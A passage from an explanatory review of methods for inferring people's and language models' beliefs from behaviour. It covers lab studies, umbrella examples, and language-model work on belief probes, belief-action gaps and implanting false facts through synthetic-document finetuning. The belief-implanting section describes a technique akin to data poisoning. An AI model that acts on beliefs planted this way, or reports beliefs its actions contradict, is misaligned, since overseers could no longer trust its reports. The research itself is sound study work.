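A player who knew exactly how fast the craft would fall, but always reacted a little late, would crash in much the same way as one who believed the game was slower. The method doesn't model slow reactions, so it would probably infer from the late presses that the player held this false belief, and the help might work just as well for that player. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard.

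A slower, steadier craft is also easier for almost anyone to land, whatever they believe. The study compared this help only with no help. Comparing it with help that slowed the craft by the same 30% without using an inferred belief would have shown how much the belief contributed.

The study also did not show that the method could detect differences between players. Because some people played with help first, the program used a model trained on everyone who had played before them. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each person's own unassisted rounds and checked that it came out the same. All 12 players may have shared one misconception, or the method may have been too coarse to tell them apart. It chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics, and game speed mattered far more than the other six numbers in each setting.

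A more direct test would pause the game mid-flight and ask players to point to where the craft will be a second later. Their answers would have the usual problems of stated beliefs, but they would not depend on how well the players landed.

### Giving teammates different information

Another approach is to control what people know. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* did this with goals instead of knowledge. The researchers used simulations to find behavioural signs that would distinguish two objectives, tested those signs on people they had told which objective to pursue, and then applied them to monkeys, which they couldn't instruct.

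Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, did something similar for beliefs. Teams of three had 15 minutes to find and treat victims in a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft. They could leave numbered blocks near rooms to tell each other what was inside. Before starting, each player received a key to the numbers, but one player's key was different:

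| Block | Key given to two players | Key given to the third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim | Ordinary victim |
| 2 | Ordinary victim | No victim |
| 3 | Critical victim | Critical victim |

Nobody told the players that their keys might differ, so the third player started with a false belief about what teammates meant by blocks 1 and 2. The researchers' program had to identify that player.

The program assumes that players notice every victim on their screen and remember each one for about five seconds. If a player puts down block 2 soon after seeing a victim, that suggests the common key, while putting down block 1 suggests the odd one. Because the players could talk to each other, the program also allows for the possibility that the team agreed on one meaning, but it doesn't use what they said.

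The program was tested on 52 missions, each left out of training when it was tested, and picked the right player 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Soares and colleagues also asked human observers to judge 12 other missions, on which the program scored 41% and the observers scored 33%, no better than guessing.

The test was too small to show much about how the program compares with human observers, though the researchers call the two comparable in accuracy. The program got five of the 12 missions right (41%), one more than the observers did. Someone guessing at random would get at least five right more than a third of the time. The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the observers, because a mission counted as wrong if they were evenly split. When the researchers counted only the more confident answers, the observers did better than the program, though on fewer missions.

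Another weakness is that the labels record which key a player received, not what the player believed when placing a block. A player with the odd key might hear a teammate say "two means there's a victim" and correct the mistake within a minute, but the label would stay the same. Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission because teams were likely to carry an agreed meaning into the second. This helps, but a team could also agree on a meaning during the first mission.

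Most of the program's errors came from players who hardly used the blocks or gave them another meaning. One player used block 2 to mark rooms full of rubble. The program counted this as evidence for the odd key, because rubble was in view and no victim was. A simulated team that always followed one of the two keys would not have exposed this problem.

### Changing a belief with a forecast

The rescue study controlled what people knew at the start. A researcher can also change a belief partway through and observe the effect on behaviour. Suppose the two neighbours, whose different beliefs and losses lead them to carry an umbrella equally often, both see a forecast they trust that puts the chance of rain at 0.5.

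| Usual belief | Loss from getting wet | Usual probability of carrying | Probability after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The forecast makes rain seem more likely to one neighbour and less likely to the other, so their behaviour changes in opposite directions. The first neighbour is about 70 times as likely as the second to carry an umbrella on five such days in a row. The forecast in effect replaces an unknown belief with a known one, so the observer can work out the loss from behaviour on forecast days, then use it to infer the usual belief from behaviour on other days.

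This assumes that the person accepts the forecast. Suppose the second neighbour ignores it and goes on carrying the umbrella with probability 0.73. An observer who thinks the neighbour now believes the chance of rain is 0.5 will calculate a loss of 8 and wrongly infer that the neighbour's usual belief was already 0.5. If the neighbour's belief moves only halfway to the forecast, from 0.8 to 0.65, the observer will infer a usual belief of 0.62. The method also assumes that the forecast affects behaviour only by changing beliefs. If hearing about rain reminds people where the umbrella is, they will carry it more often without any change in what they believe.

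Using several forecasts makes the method depend less on people trusting them completely. If people move some of the way towards each forecast, the one that leaves their behaviour unchanged matches their own belief. For the second neighbour, that forecast is 0.8 whether they move halfway or all the way, and the observer doesn't need to know the loss or the cost of carrying. But some people may treat a forecast as new evidence to add to their own. Someone who had already noticed dark clouds might become surer of rain after hearing a forecast that matched their belief.

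### Announcements outside the laboratory

Researchers studying ordinary life usually can't control what people believe, but they can use announcements that other people make. Suppose a café emails its regular customers that it will be closed next week. Customers who read the email should go elsewhere, while those who never received it may still walk to the café. A method that infers beliefs from the early part of each walk should find that more people in the second group think the café is open. If the inferred beliefs change by the same amount in both groups after the email, the method is probably responding to something else, such as the weather.

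The mailing list shows who received the news, but not who read or believed it. Rawat and Rust mention models of "rational inattention", in which getting information takes time or effort. A busy customer may sensibly leave the email unopened and still believe the café is open. Researchers would also need to know that the two groups behaved alike before the announcement, since people who sign up for a café's emails probably go there more often.

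A closure changes the world as well as people's beliefs. Customers who find the door locked know the café is shut whether or not they read the email, so each person's first walk after the closure is the most useful. An unannounced early reopening would also help. Customers who still stayed away might well believe the café was shut, although some might have found a place they liked better. The 2002 reform of liver allocation is harder to use in this way, because doctors could follow the new rules without changing their beliefs.

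## Language models as test agents

A language model can act on something it doesn't believe, as a doctor can when following a new rule. If a researcher tells the model that it expects rain, it will probably take an umbrella, but it may only be role-playing.

Language models are still attractive as test agents because they can do more than hand-coded agents. A hand-coded neighbour can only carry an umbrella or leave it at home, while a language model can also check the forecast, ring a friend, change its plans and explain why. But its beliefs are harder to find out. The hand-coded neighbour's 0.4 chance of rain is stored in a file, whereas none of a language model's billions of parameters is labelled as the chance of rain.

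To get an accurate record of a language model's beliefs, researchers write a belief into a story, ask the model questions, or train it on a claim. A "known belief" means something different in each case.

### Beliefs written into a story

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, write short stories to test how well language models understand people. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Some test items mention whether Noor saw the swap and ask what she believes is in the pitcher. The "backward belief" items omit whether she saw it and describe what she does next, so the reader has to infer from her action whether she noticed.

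In another story, a pearl diver called Mei spots an oyster that she believes contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. According to the label, she still believes it contains a pearl.

Mei might instead have seen the octopus and gone down to check, although that is the less natural reading. Suppose a reader thinks she was equally likely to have seen it or missed it, and that she would dive 95% of the time if she had missed it and 20% of the time if she had seen it. Given that she dived, the probability that she still believes the pearl is there is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 0.83, whereas the label implies a probability of 1.

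People who took the test chose the labelled belief 82% of the time when it was true and 72% of the time when it was false. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned the truth, but uncertainty alone doesn't explain it. If the labelled belief were always the more likely one, a careful reader would choose it every time, even if it were only 83% likely. So either people made mistakes, or the label was not the best answer in some stories, and a method that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong on those.

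GPT-4 also took the test it had written. Without an example to follow, it answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a backward item correctly for only 40% of the stories. Gandhi and colleagues accept that testing a model on items it wrote looks circular, but argue that a model can understand a situation well enough to write about it and still fail to reason back from the action. GPT-4's low score supports their argument. However, a writer who starts with a belief and invents a matching action has solved only the forward problem. For the label to be right, the action must also be unlikely under other beliefs.

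Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check this with *BASIS*, a set of 390 cases in which someone asks an assistant for help but misunderstands their own problem. In their example, a program stops because it can't find a package. The user believes the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is actually installed, but the program is running in a different software environment.

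A language model wrote each user's hidden belief, what the user had seen, and the user's request. It then wrote the ten turns of interaction leading up to that request. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored each case from 0 to 5 on several criteria, including whether the user's actions and thoughts uniquely implied the hidden belief. The researchers regenerated cases that scored below 4 and discarded any that still failed after five attempts.

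On this criterion, which matters most for inferring beliefs, the typical case only just met the standard. GPT-5.2's average scores ranged from 4.01 to 4.21 across the four subject areas, and human experts' from 3.96 to 4.21. GPT-5.2's scores for whether the belief suited the user's background were much higher, at 4.85 to 4.99.

A score of 4 for "uniquely" is also hard to interpret, since either another belief fits the evidence or none does. A user who asks for a package to be reinstalled might think the existing copy is damaged. A better check would be to write down two or three rival beliefs and ask how probable the user's actions are under each. The checker also saw the user's thoughts, which may reveal the belief even when the actions don't.

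After reading all ten turns, the best models scored between 64% and 75% for identifying the hidden belief, depending on the subject. The shortfall could come from mistakes by the models or from problems with the labels. Asking people to solve the same cases would help show which.

BASIS was mainly designed to test whether assistants give better help when they take the user's belief into account, and the labels do matter for that task. Models generally proposed better solutions when Ruan and colleagues gave them the labelled beliefs and user profiles, and worse ones when the labels came from unrelated cases. But a label that names the user's mistake also hints at the solution, so this result doesn't show that the user's actions reveal the belief.

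### Asking the model

Researchers can question a language model about its beliefs more easily than they can question a person. They can copy everything the model has seen and done so far and add the question only to the copy. The original continues without seeing the question, so asking can't change its behaviour, whereas it could in Rutström and Wilcox's game.

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, used this approach to study agents that carry out household tasks described in text. These agents sometimes see a knife on the counter and then go looking for a knife. To find out what an agent believed, the researchers did the following:

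1. They took the agent's history up to that moment and added a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key was in the box.
2. They read the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and subtracted the second from the first.
3. They asked the same question with no history and subtracted that result, to correct for any general tendency to answer yes or no.

Suppose that, given the agent's history, "yes" scores 3 and "no" scores 1, a difference of 2. If the difference is 2.5 without the history, the corrected value is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the history shifts the agent slightly towards "no".

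Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what the agent had just seen. The agents had no strong belief about the relevant fact before the previous action. After acting, but before seeing the result, they had a strong, mistaken belief, and seeing the result barely changed it. The researchers call this belief inertia. It remained in 95% of cases when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, so the agents had not simply lost track of the observation in a long record.

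They say that the answers track the agents' behaviour, but their main check compares each answer with the next thought the agent wrote. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". This close agreement between two things the model wrote doesn't show that either guided what the agent did.

In a further experiment, which comes closer to testing how the agents act, Wang and colleagues added a description of the true situation to the history. The agents then answered correctly and completed more tasks. This fits the idea that false beliefs had caused some of their failures, but telling an agent where the knife is should help it whether or not the questions measured its beliefs.

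A model's actions can contradict its reports. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked but moved that way anyway. Anyone who inferred its belief from the move would have concluded that it hadn't noticed the wall.

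Okcu and colleagues also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes always correctly identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open. This shows that the model had the information. But the researchers had trained the probes to find the true state of the grid, so such probes are poorly suited to finding false beliefs.

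They then used the model's moves to infer the value it assigned to each position, and calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move under the decoded belief. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, even though the probes' estimates of the model's position became less certain. This suggests that reasoning helped the model use the information it already had. However, the inferred values predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

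*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes a test that does not require estimating a model's preferences. The researchers ask a model for a probability, ask it to make a decision about the same case in a separate conversation, and compare both with the actual outcome. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model had when it decided, the decision should not help predict the outcome beyond what the probability already does.

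For example, suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.4 on 100 days and takes an umbrella on half of them.

| Decision | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Leaves it | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The model's stated probability of 0.4 is right on average, but its choices differ between wet and dry days, so its decisions must have used information that its answers left out. An agent that answered and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also require choices to shift consistently as the stated probability rises.

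Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to medical diagnosis and found that the models' stated probabilities left out some of the information the models had used, though not much in the strongest models. The tests assume that a model's values don't depend on the details of the case. A model that preferred to treat older patients, and also underestimated how often they were ill, could fail the tests despite reporting its beliefs honestly. They accept that they couldn't distinguish such a preference from a belief, and choose to count it as part of the belief.

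In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide the best evidence that questions can measure the beliefs behind a model's decisions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions, including requests for probabilities, ordinary decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict answers they had held back.

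For the strongest models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that the researchers got from using all the other answers. Asking one question is therefore a good way to find out what will drive a strong model's single decisions, though the study did not cover long tasks like those of the household agents.

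Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can depend on the reasoning it has just written. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. A model might believe that a player is probably the werewolf after one piece of reasoning, and that the player probably isn't after another. An accurate record of such a model's beliefs has to come from the same run as the behaviour.

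### Training a belief into the model

Researchers can try to implant a belief in a language model instead of looking for one it already has. In synthetic document finetuning, one model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train another model on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to teach models false claims such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. To find out how deeply a model believed a claim, they considered three things:

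- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related tasks? They asked it to write code for a smart oven, for instance, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the claim when someone argues against it, or when told that its training included something false?
- **Internal representation.** Does a probe that has learned to distinguish true statements from false ones classify the claim as true?

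They tested 24 false claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Stating a claim in the prompt often led the model to use it in related tasks, but the model tended to give it up under pressure. An observer who saw only the oven code could have mistaken a prompted model for one that believed the claim. Directly editing the model's internal numbers worked poorly on most tests. When trained on documents, the model usually used the claims widely and defended them in argument. In a related experiment, giving another model more time to reason made little difference.

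The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the mistakes in a passage that stated the law, the model identified the law as false. A researcher who inferred the model's belief from its physics answers would conclude that it believed the law, while one who used its criticism of the passage would conclude that it didn't. Calling either conclusion wrong would be arbitrary, because the training documents don't determine which belief the model has.

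Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on a smaller model to detect implanted falsehoods. The probes found most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. The model may still believe an implanted claim that a probe can pick out. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that style.

Training a model on a claim therefore doesn't guarantee a belief that guides action, though for plausible claims it often produces something close to one. But a recovery test needs many agents with different beliefs, and this method requires a separate training run for each.

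In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get around this by training a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. In one example, the claim is that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and they ask the model how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. The model counts as believing a claim only if it acts on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

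On simple questions about new claims, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 other claims and 86% after training on 10,000. But when challenged, the trained model gave up its claims more easily than models trained on a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger write that behaviour can't show whether a model believes a claim or has only learned to go along with it, so they also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity. They found no sign that the trained model was treating the claims as false.

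They also rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on some tests. They recognise that this may only have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt. Once researchers train a model to pass a test of belief, a good score on that test is weaker evidence of what the model believes.

Implanting one belief can also change others. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that, of two small models tested, the smaller one changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger one kept those beliefs more reliably but did not always adjust related ones. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. By contrast, a programmer can change the probability a coded neighbour assigns to rain from 0.4 to 0.6 and know that nothing else has changed.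 These experiments also implant claims as simply true, and don't show how to make a model assign a claim a probability of exactly 0.4.

### Realistic behaviour or known beliefs

Suppose a researcher tells a language model to act as the neighbour who puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and has the usual losses. The model takes the umbrella on 88% of simulated mornings, so a method that assumes a consistency of 1 infers a belief of 0.5.

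If the neighbour were hand-coded, the researcher would know that the method was wrong. A language model, though, may really have acted on a belief of 0.5. Or it may have used 0.4 but chosen twice as consistently as the method assumes, or acted as if getting wet carried a penalty of 12.5 instead of 10. The researcher can't tell whether the method or the record is wrong, which is the problem simulated agents were meant to solve.

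| Test agent | What the researcher knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded agent | Its exact belief and choice rule | Whether real agents behave like it |
| Character in a story | The belief the writer intended | Whether the character's actions imply it |
| Language model answering questions | What it says it believes | Whether that belief guides its actions |
| Language model trained on a claim | What its training documents treated as true | Whether it uses the claim consistently, and which other beliefs changed |

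The trade-off seems less severe for the strongest models, since Smolin and Wilder could predict most of these models' individual decisions from one inferred belief. But strong models may be poor stand-ins for people. In the games described earlier, people often acted against their stated beliefs, so a model that never did would be a less realistic test.

Simulations with language models are still useful, partly because surveys and experiments with people are expensive, hard to scale up and sometimes ethically difficult. A language model can respond to a policy nobody has tried, in many different roles, and explain its response. It can also do things no programmer thought to include, which is useful for testing methods that infer beliefs. For example, a language model playing the Minecraft rescue game might give the blocks a new meaning, as one player did, and researchers could then test whether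 their method still works.

In *Position*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept much of this case but argue that simulating society requires simulating thought. They imagine a simulated town meeting about compulsory flood insurance, with agents representing coastal residents, poorer renters and others. The agents all agree on a subsidy and talk about "equity" and "resilience", but none mentions losing a home or paying more tax. Their speeches sound plausible but don't come from beliefs about how the policy would affect the groups they represent.

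To prevent this, they propose giving each agent an explicit network of beliefs and causes that researchers can inspect and change. For example, if an agent opposes surveillance because it distrusts the police, its opinion should change sensibly when local residents would run the surveillance instead.

One objection is that real people contradict themselves and often make up reasons afterwards. Li and colleagues reply that they don't expect perfect consistency, but that people's contradictions have causes, such as conflicting loyalties, and a good simulation should represent them. This is reasonable if the aim is to understand why people hold their opinions. Someone who only wants to predict how a town will vote may not need such a simulation, and can check the prediction against the result.

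An explicit network would give researchers a true record of the agent's beliefs only if it controlled what the agent did. Suppose a program stores the neighbour's 0.4 and passes it to a language model, which decides whether to take the umbrella. The model might not use the number, just as gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall it had reported. Researchers could change the stored belief to 0.8 and see whether the model took the umbrella more often. An increase would show that the number mattered, but not that the model was acting on exactly 0.8. Researchers could guarantee that the agent acted on the stored number by having a fixed rule choose the action and using the language model only for conversation, but the agent's choices would then be as simple as the coded neighbour's.
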